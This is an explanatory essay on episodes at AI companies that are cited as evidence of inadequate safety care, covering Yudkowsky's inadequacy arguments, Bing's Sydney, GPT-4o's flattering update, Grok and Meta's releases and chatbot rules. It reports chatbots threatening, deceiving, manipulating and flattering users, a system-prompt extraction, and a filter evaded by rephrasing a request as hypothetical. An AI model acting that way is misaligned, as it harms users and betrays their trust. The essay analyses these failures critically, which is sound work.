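# AI Company Episodes Cited as Evidence of Inadequate Care

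## What the episodes are said to prove

The few companies that train the most capable general AI models are known in the field as frontier companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models. Founders or chief executives at all of these companies except Meta have said publicly that AI much smarter than people could cause a catastrophe for human civilization or kill everyone. They kept building it, and people arguing about whether the catastrophe will happen now cite how carefully they do so as evidence.

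Pessimists here are people who think advanced AI will very likely cause catastrophe unless development stops. They often put the probability above ninety percent. They base part of their case on episodes, which are events at AI companies or decisions the companies made, such as a chatbot that threatened its users, safety researchers who quit, and tests that a company cut short before a launch. Pessimists take these episodes to show that the companies lack adequate care, meaning the level of caution and competence that the risk requires. That level may be much higher than normal industry practice.

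A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In pre-release testing, a company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, and whether it behaves badly, for instance by deceiving the people it works for. The company then reports the tests and the known risks in a system card, which some companies call a model card. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. The company writes these rules itself and can change them. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

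The underlying technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The pessimists worry most about alignment in two kinds of system more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most mental work, and a superintelligence would far exceed them.

### Civilizational inadequacy

Much of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives a general account of why societies leave obvious problems unsolved. He calls a part of society adequate at a task if no easy, visible way of doing better is left unused. Stock markets come close to this in one narrow respect, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading on it, while most institutions offer no such reward for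 noticing a mistake.

Yudkowsky's main example is a feeding formula. Some babies with bowel problems need to be fed through a vein, and for decades American hospitals gave them a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. In one trial, 37 percent of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 percent of those on fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the fish oil formula, and the law forbade selling it across state lines. Nobody wanted the babies to die, and Yudkowsky attributes failures like this to people who don't suffer the consequences of their decisions, to decision-makers who can't tell which of their many advisers to believe, and above all to arrangements that everyone would like to leave but that nobody can leave alone without ending up worse off. Economists call this last kind of arrangement a bad Nash equilibrium. Civilizational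 inadequacy is the claim that society's institutions predictably fail at such problems, even when the stakes are known.

This might carry over to AI. A company that stops on its own hands the lead to a rival, and a chief executive with no background in alignment has to choose between experts who contradict each other. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrate the second point with bank passwords in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The person who wrote the American guidelines that demanded short strings of odd characters apologized for them in 2017, since long, memorable phrases are harder for a machine to guess. Banks were still demanding the odd characters in 2025, even though they employ security experts. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to assume that AI companies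 are hiding some greater competence.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from the supplement, grants that competition between companies explains part of the behaviour but argues that habit and optimism explain more. It argues that people in the field have grown used to enormous risks and fond of hopeful ideas that nobody can yet test.

A diagnosis this flexible is easy to overuse. Yudkowsky himself warned in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the 2017 book, that a sloppy cynic will find inadequacy everywhere, whether or not it is there. One of his own prominent examples has since been corrected. He had argued that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy cost the country trillions of dollars, and that he could tell this from reading economics blogs. As support, he cited growth of 2.3 percent after the bank changed course in 2013, saying that output had been falling before.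 In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, apart from the Great Recession. He could find no clear break in the trend after the change, though he does not think the new policy was a mistake. The case was supposed to show how reliably an outsider can see that experts are failing, and it shows much less than that. The theory gives good reason to examine closely how AI companies behave, but it cannot replace that examination.

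### Six dimensions of an adequate project

MIRI (2017) scheduled the book for 16 November 2017. That month, Yudkowsky wrote a document for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published a lightly edited version in 2022. The document is the most explicit statement of what pessimists mean by adequate care. Yudkowsky describes six dimensions and grades each from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with higher grades for some, and he considers anything below "adequate" to be inadequate.

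| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in control do not oppose the very idea of aligning AI | The whole command structure, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can leave a discovery unpublished, at some cost to themselves | Everyone accepts secrecy, and information stays with those who need it |
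| Strong operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot silently steal the code without an unusual effort; staff pass clearance-style screening; the code sits on machines with no outside connection |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship, and speak vaguely of sharing the benefits | Leaders commit to something like what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and put not doing harm themselves first |
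| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly grasp that AI will not simply obey, and have hired people to work on it | A technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority to carry them out; everyone expects the work to be terribly hard |
| Requisite resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The demands are this steep because Yudkowsky expects a period of at least a year in which a project has an AGI that it cannot yet safely use to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone who got the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. On this view, a single leak is fatal, so secrecy and security have to be close to perfect, and the project needs a long lead to have that year at all.

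He wrote that no project qualified in 2017 or came close, and he placed DeepMind somewhat ahead of OpenAI. In a strategy summary from the same year, MIRI agreed that no project met the conditions but added that there were various ways one could come to meet them, a milder verdict than the pessimists give today.

The list is older than Anthropic and xAI, and it is an odd standard for judging companies today in other ways too. It treats secrecy about research as a virtue, whereas many of the episodes are complaints that a company told the public too little. A company could keep its methods secret and still publish its test results, so a critic has to say which kind of openness is at issue. The row on alignment mindset is a more serious problem, because a reader who does not already share Yudkowsky's judgment cannot check a company against it. Yudkowsky calls it the hardest dimension and admits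 that he has no instructions for reaching it that do not depend on particular people. He wrote that at the time it essentially required trusting himself or Soares, with a partial exception for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

### The argument in premises

Put as briefly as possible, the pessimists argue as follows:

1. Aligning a superintelligence is very hard and leaves little room for error.
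2. So success requires adequate care.
3. The episodes show that the companies' care falls short of that.
4. So failure is likely, and the failure would be a catastrophe.

The best-known defence of the first premise is "AGI Ruin", an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2022 as a list of 43 numbered points. Engineers normally learn from things that break, but he argues that nobody would survive the first serious failure of an AI able to kill everyone. The design therefore has to be right on the "first critical try". He also argues that time would be limited, guessing that five other projects would have the power to destroy the world within two years of the leading project gaining it. He would accept an AI that was powerful enough to end the danger and had a less than even chance of killing a billion people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's supplement, he and Soares argue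 that developers must align an AI before it is strong enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions that they could never try out in advance.

"AGI Ruin" discusses conduct only briefly. In the last seven of its 43 points, Yudkowsky says that the field has no plan that would survive scrutiny and that its leading people leave others to find the flaws in their ideas. The other 36 points are nearly all about the technology and the race to build it.

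The 2025 book discusses the companies at greater length, but the order of the argument is the same. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say first that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and then that today's companies would fail even if it were possible. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, as firms that cut corners and remained giants of their industries. They say Anthropic earns praise for caution only because observers grade it "on a curve". The episodes are therefore a secondary argument for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose first claim would lead them to expect disaster even if every frontier company became scrupulous.

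Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with bridges. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least ten thousand times higher. The engineers' figure is a design target based on long experience of bridges, while Amodei's is a guess about how AI will turn out for the whole world, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call such numbers guesses. Even so, an engineer who guessed that a bridge was that likely to fail would not open it to traffic.

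Michael Dickens argues in the opposite direction in a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starting from the conduct. He contrasts the Apollo programme, with its many simulations and planning for remote possibilities, with the world's response to COVID, and asks which of them the work on alignment resembles. He then lists failings. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on safety, gives them failing marks in almost every category. More than a hundred times as much money goes into making AI capable as into making it safe. Companies drop commitments when they come due, and his main example is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which in his account removed every earlier promise to pause development under certain conditions. Companies also lobby against regulation. Every company with an alignment plan intends to have AI solve the problem, which he takes as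 an admission that people cannot solve it in time. He concludes that he cannot see how the risk of extinction could be below 25 percent on the present course.

A 25 percent risk is large, but far below ninety percent. Dickens says he cannot imagine how someone could see all these failings and still be more than 75 percent confident of survival. This is a reasonable challenge to optimists, but he does not calculate the figure from the list of failings. He also says he can imagine a world where the companies still race but take the problem seriously, and the risk is lower than 25 percent. His estimate therefore depends on how the companies behave and should fall if they behave better, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate would change little.

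All of them depend on the first premise, which is the one critics dispute most strongly. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Many alignment researchers expect a gradual climb with many visible failures. If they are right, a careless company would get warnings, and probably some smaller disasters, before it could do anything irreversible. But someone can doubt Yudkowsky's technical picture and still be worried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026) uses his 2022 list as a baseline, surveys the progress since then, and still answers "Very likely not" to whether the work will be finished in time.

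### Two claims about care

People who cite the episodes often conflate two claims. The first is that the companies are careless by ordinary standards, such as those we would apply to a bank or a carmaker. The second is that ordinary diligence is not enough for this problem.

The book's supplement includes an example of the first claim. In 2025 OpenAI released tools that let ChatGPT act on a user's email, and outsiders soon found ways to make it leak private messages. People can object to that without a theory of superintelligence. The second claim is about the failures that normal industries can survive. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed the software, and flying continued. Ordinary safety practice develops from accidents like these, and it works because the industry gets another chance. If superintelligence allows no second chance, a company could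 match aviation's best safety habits and still fail.

Skipped tests and broken promises support the first claim but reveal very little about how hard alignment is. The second claim rests on the technical arguments in "AGI Ruin" and the book, so a spotless company record would not refute it. Either claim, if true, is enough to establish the third premise, because a company that falls below the ordinary standard also falls below a higher one. A company that shows it follows normal industry practice has therefore answered only the first claim.

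The remedies differ too. In other industries, regulators, courts and shareholders have sometimes corrected companies that were careless by ordinary standards. If ordinary diligence is too little, better-run companies would not be enough, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want the work to stop.

The evidence includes public releases that went wrong, beginning with Bing's Sydney chatbot in 2023, and leaked documents and testimony about the OpenAI board crisis later that year. It also includes resignations, testing records, security incidents, outside groups' scorecards, and the histories of companies whose founders promised to be safer than their rivals. The weight of this evidence depends on how much more probable such episodes are if the pessimists are right than if they are wrong (the likelihood ratio). It also depends on selection effects, since most episodes became public only because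 something failed or somebody talked.

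## Bing's Sydney and later chatbot releases that went wrong

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within two weeks people were publishing conversations in which it had insulted them, threatened them or professed to love them. The chatbot, code-named Sydney at Microsoft, ran on a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. The public knows more about this episode than about most, because users posted the replies and people close to both companies have since talked about what came before the launch.

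### The tests in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one it launched, and some users complained. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen, then told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm the replies independently but noted that they closely resemble those other users got three months later. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another part of the thread, in which Sydney told Gupta that it did not need or want feedback.

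A second user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) found, in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, that the customer service representative on the forum could not work out which product the users meant. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

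Matsakis forgives executives for not reading a few forum posts, but companies test products on the public to get such posts. Microsoft told reporters in the same month that what it learned in India had informed the new Bing, yet these complaints apparently never reached the people who decided on the launch.

### The launch and the conversations

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and stressed that AI should have human preferences and respect societal norms (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group of users.

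Chatbots like Sydney predict what text should come next, based on hidden instructions written by the company, the conversation so far and, in Sydney's case, any web pages a search has just found. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Sydney to reveal its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked Sydney about himself, it found his posts, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, a long blog post about that week, treats this exchange as the one that started the alarm and collects many others. In one, Sydney sent the philosopher Seth Lazar a threat that then disappeared from his screen.

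Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had the conversation that made Sydney famous. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. He then asked what destructive acts might satisfy such a self, and Sydney wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. A stock refusal then replaced the list, so a filter was evidently removing text only after the user had seen it. Roose got a similar list by asking the question hypothetically. Later he asked Sydney to tell him a secret, and it replied that it was in love with him. When he said he was married, Sydney insisted that he was unhappy in the marriage and kept returning to the subject until he ended the conversation.

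What the episode can prove depends partly on how much users prompted the behavior. Mowshowitz thinks Roose mostly got what he asked for, since a program that predicts text will write a dark side if someone asks it to imagine one. That seems right about the list of destructive acts, but less so about the declarations of love, which Roose was trying to get away from. Other users did little to prompt such responses. One only asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Sydney insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and told the user they had "not been a good user". When an Associated Press reporter asked the chatbot to explain its earlier mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

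### Microsoft's repair and its explanation

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day. It also made the chatbot end the conversation when anyone asked about Sydney or its feelings. These limits worked, but they made the chatbot less useful to people doing long pieces of research, and Microsoft then relaxed them slowly, as Digital Trends reported.

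Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search, wrote in the company's official explanation that very long conversations can confuse the underlying model and lead to answers that are less accurate or in a tone the company did not intend. This fits Roose's two-hour conversation much better than it fits the threat von Hagen received after asking a short question about himself. Ribas also did not explain why a confused model would become hostile rather than dull. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies and that Microsoft had, bizarrely, removed those guardrails. He called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone.

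The most detailed account of the cause came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. In February 2023 he guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Branwen supposed that Microsoft had neither the data nor the time to repeat this. He thought it had instead trained the raw model on some sample dialogues, added live web searches and rushed the result out before Google could announce a chatbot.

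Microsoft confirmed in March that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, so Branwen had the model right. Neither company has published an account of the training that would settle the rest. Gupta's complaint predates ChatGPT, so Sydney was already hostile before ChatGPT set off a race. That race may explain why Microsoft launched when it did, but haste seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for Sydney's behavior.

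### The warning from OpenAI and the safety board

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly and had warned, in wording relayed by Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT, of "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more". According to Digital Trends' account of the same report, OpenAI specifically mentioned inaccurate or bizarre replies. Microsoft went ahead, and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* directly connects the ignored warning to the replies that followed.

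The Journal's unnamed sources were people familiar with the partnership, and its story makes OpenAI look good. The story is still plausible because the two companies were rivals as well as partners. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* reports that Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, though some thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. Microsoft's AI staff also complained of limited access to OpenAI's technology, which lends some support to Branwen's guess that they had to improvise.

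Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was meant to handle situations like this. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a document for the British government's AI safety summit that the companies had set up this Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. Microsoft presents the board as a precaution taken well before any law required it and names GPT-4 among the models it reviewed.

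Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the company's safety procedures, including its board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. As an example, he cited a new version of Bing that Microsoft had quietly tested in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that the board never approved the test.

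Sherwood News criticized the claim, pointing out that it was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article and that it rested on what "some employees believed". That was a fair criticism in 2024, but the claim has looked stronger since Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, presents the deployment of GPT-4 in India as fact and as one of the red flags behind the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023.

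It is still unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an older model. If it was GPT-4, the unapproved test produced a correct warning about the model three months before the launch, and nobody acted on it. OpenAI's testers spent six months on GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI released the model under its own name in March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft's release.

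### How pessimists and Microsoft read the launch

Mowshowitz described the launch as an effort to release the product first, whatever it took. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, at first thought the Indian complaint was a hoax. He could not believe that Microsoft had known about the problem in November and carried on, forcing Google to give up its caution to keep up.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil* that companies like Microsoft and OpenAI will release systems that are "utterly insane just to show off a demo", and he signed a petition to switch Sydney off. He does not claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, and he grants that Sydney was too incoherent to threaten the world and that a few of the screenshots might be fakes. He worries about the habit of releasing such systems, because nobody had noticed Sydney's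 disturbing behavior until the public had the model. He expects a much more capable model to have unnoticed behaviors too.

Pessimists argue that a company under competitive pressure released a visibly misbehaving model against its supplier's advice and never fully explained the misbehavior. These claims are well supported, except that whether the misbehavior was visible depends on whether anyone in charge had looked at how the model was behaving.

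Microsoft's defenders can point out that Sydney did little damage beyond upsetting some people and embarrassing the company. Gulf News' *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* records that Microsoft told users from the start that this was an early preview that could give unexpected answers. The company fixed the worst of the behaviour in ten days. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that researchers, engineers and policy staff had studied the possible harms before the release. They evidently spent little time on long conversations, perhaps because people do not usually have two-hour conversations with a search engine.

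Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who led consumer marketing, likewise told Axios that nobody can perfect a product in a lab, so a company has to test it with people. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* rejects this argument and calls on companies to keep new systems in the lab until they have fully tested them.

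Scott was partly right, since an ordinary user in India found the problem and no lab did. But that user found it in a limited public trial before the launch, so the trial had worked and Microsoft failed to use the result. Scott's defence should also trouble him more than it seems to, because if a model's makers cannot discover how it will behave until the public has it, then testing before release cannot be relied on to catch a model that would be dangerous on its first day. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by the "first critical try".

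The low stakes weaken the inference about habits. Shipping a flawed product makes sense when the flaws can do little harm, and a company that took that risk in 2023 might behave differently with a model that could help someone make a weapon. Microsoft had reason to think the stakes were low, because Sydney could do little besides search and write, but it had a weaker understanding of how Sydney would behave.

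Microsoft had already seen a chatbot release go wrong in 2016, when it took Tay offline in under 24 hours after the bot began posting racist abuse on Twitter. Scott said in February 2023 that Tay had pushed Microsoft to solve these problems to avoid repeating the mistake. Meta had also withdrawn its scientific chatbot Galactica a few months before Sydney's launch. In February 2024 Microsoft was again investigating its chatbot, by then called Copilot. A user had told it that emojis caused them extreme pain because of post-traumatic stress disorder. Copilot kept using them and added, "I don’t care if you live or die," according to Fortune (2024).

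### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's own best-known failure of this kind took the opposite form. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's original safety tests into a single week the year before. After the update, users posted replies in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on having stopped their medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

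On 2 May OpenAI published a review of the ChatGPT update, explaining what went wrong in much more detail than Microsoft had for Sydney. Reinforcement learning can combine several scoring signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

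In the review, OpenAI also said that its decision to launch was wrong. Its automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users showed that people liked the new version, but some of the expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results, and it relied on those results. It promised that behaviour problems could from then on stop a launch even when the measurements looked good.

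This is worse than Sydney in one respect, because OpenAI's decision-makers knew of the testers' doubts and overruled them, whereas the Indian complaints seem never to have reached Microsoft's. OpenAI fixed the problem faster than Microsoft and explained it far better. But the potential for harm was also greater, because people whose delusions a chatbot praises may not realize that something has gone wrong, as people it insults do. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI that month, after Florida sued in June. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence.

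### Grok

xAI has the poorest record of the three companies. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users in public on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions and promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions. These told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist.

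xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. Microsoft had been about to offer Grok 4 to its business customers but held back over concerns about the model's behaviour. Its staff spent July red teaming the model (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly", according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Microsoft may have become more careful since rushing Sydney out in 2023, though delaying a rival's model also did it much less harm than delaying its own would have.

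The worst Grok failure came at the turn of 2026. Users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them, and it did this to photographs of thousands of women and some children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January xAI first restricted the image tool on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. Only later did it say that it would block such edits of real people.

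Three months later, Musk testified against OpenAI, presenting himself as a defender of AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok's racist posts and sexual images had not yet come up at the trial that week.

This release had real victims, so it cannot be defended, as Sydney's could be, on the grounds that little harm resulted. The misuse was easy to foresee in a tool that lets customers edit photographs of strangers. Releasing it was careless by the ordinary standards for consumer products.

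### Behaviour in public and care behind the scenes

Failures of this kind recurred at three companies over three years, and on two occasions people had noticed the problem before the launch. Public failures are good evidence of how a product behaved on release and how quickly its maker repaired it. The companies differ a great deal on repair. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and explained the mistake, while xAI promised better controls in May and had a worse failure in July.

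These episodes are much weaker evidence about how carefully a company handles systems that could do serious damage. Users notice rudeness and flattery and share screenshots of them. But ordinary use might not reveal that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or that it behaved well only while its makers were testing it. A company could release an obnoxious chatbot after checking carefully for both problems, or a polite one without checking for either.

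The test in India is more informative than anything Sydney wrote to Roose. By the available accounts, Microsoft gave users there access to GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which existed to review powerful models before public use. GPT-4 turned out not to be dangerous, but the board was supposed to determine that before the public used it.

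## Meta's record from Galactica to the companion chatbot rules

Several of Meta's AI releases have gone wrong since 2022, so its record can show whether a company becomes more careful after public failures. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and had final authority throughout this period.

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists that it had trained on 48 million scientific articles and other texts. Its makers aimed for "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks" (quoted in Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025, *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*), including summarizing publications and annotating proteins. Silicon Republic reported that Meta also said Galactica could write scientific papers and encyclopedia articles with references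 and formulas.

Galactica made up much of what it wrote. Like Sydney, it predicted likely text, and nothing in that process checks whether a reference exists. MIT Technology Review reported that Galactica invented papers, credited some of them to real scientists, and produced an article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that it could produce papers that looked authoritative but were badly wrong.

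Meta closed the Galactica demo after three days. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had tweeted on launch day that a user could type text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything". When the demo closed, he complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it" and asked whether the critics were happy. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes both tweets and objects to a scientist promoting a product and then resenting criticism of it.

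LeCun had a better argument than the tweet suggests. As Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, recounts it in *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, people had long feared that language models would be misused, but this had largely not happened. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) added that similarly powerful models were already freely available and no flood of fake news had followed. These points address only the fear of misuse, and scientists who used Galactica as Meta suggested also got invented references.

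ChatGPT also invented references, but people loved it, partly because OpenAI had not offered it as a tool for writing science. Galactica was a weak product that Meta oversold and released too soon, and it did little harm. The release still looks careless because Meta had a recent warning from BlenderBot, a chatbot it had released that August. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* says BlenderBot made "offensive and untrue" statements.

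### The LLaMA leak and open weights

Meta was more guarded with its next model, LLaMA. When it announced the model in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers, officials and members of civil society who applied. About a week later, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), an anonymous user posted download links for the smallest and largest versions on the message board 4chan. Meta had already sent the weights to many outsiders, any of whom could have passed on a copy, so the leak probably didn't involve a break-in.

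In June two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg. According to Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*, they argued that Meta seemed to have made no "meaningful risk assessment in advance of release", even though a leak was a realistic prospect. They feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and that some experts saw the letter as a threat to everyone who publishes models. A week later, reports emerged that Meta wanted to let businesses use the next version. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

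So after losing control of one model, Meta responded by publishing the weights of the next. Zuckerberg defended the policy in an open letter in July 2024, arguing that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them, and that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway. Outside scrutiny makes ordinary software safer because the maker can send every user a fix. But a company can't fix or recall copies of a model once it has published the weights, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out of it. This matters little while models are weak, but a great deal once a model could help someone make a weapon. Publishing such a model's weights would fail outright the operational security requirement on Yudkowsky's 2017 list of what an adequate project needs.

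Meta has since become less open. In April 2026, it launched Muse Spark, its most powerful model at the time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it offered the model in its own apps and planned a private preview for selected partners. Meta may have limited access for safety, to keep an expensive model from rivals, or both.

### The Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team worked on preventing harm from the company's AI products. In June 2022 Meta moved the team into a group called Social Impact and returned much of the company's other AI work to the product groups (Meta, 2022). Three months later it closed a separate team, Responsible Innovation, which considered the possible downsides of products. Taylor (2022) pointed out in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that a vice president had been praising that team only a year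 before.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team as well. Most of the team's members went to the team that builds generative AI products and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said they would keep supporting responsible development across the company and that Meta would keep investing in it.

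There is a respectable case for moving responsible AI specialists into product teams, because they see the product earlier and can change more of it. But they also end up working for managers who have launch dates to meet. Within months of the Responsible AI team's break-up, Meta's child safety staff were asking for limits on the company's new companion chatbots, and the leaders of the generative AI group rejected some of the requests. Nobody can know whether a separate Responsible AI team would have got those limits adopted.

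### The Content Risk Standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which were open to users aged 13 and over. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and so had the company's chief ethicist, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* gives a further limit on role play with children. The main rules were these:

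| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; praise for a child's attractiveness, with a sample reply to an eight-year-old | Calling a child under 13 sexually desirable; describing sexual acts to a child in role play |
| Health | False information, such as quartz crystals as a treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" |
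| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| Public figures | A false story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if the bot adds that it is untrue | Nude images of Taylor Swift |
| Violence | Images of someone punching or kicking an adult, even an old one | Gore and death |

Meta's chatbot rules stated that an acceptable reply was not necessarily an ideal one. Any company that trains a chatbot has to decide which replies are acceptable, and some of the examples in the rules were hard cases. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech at Stanford Law School, was still puzzled by what Meta allowed. She pointed out that a platform letting a user post something vile is different from a company's own product writing it.

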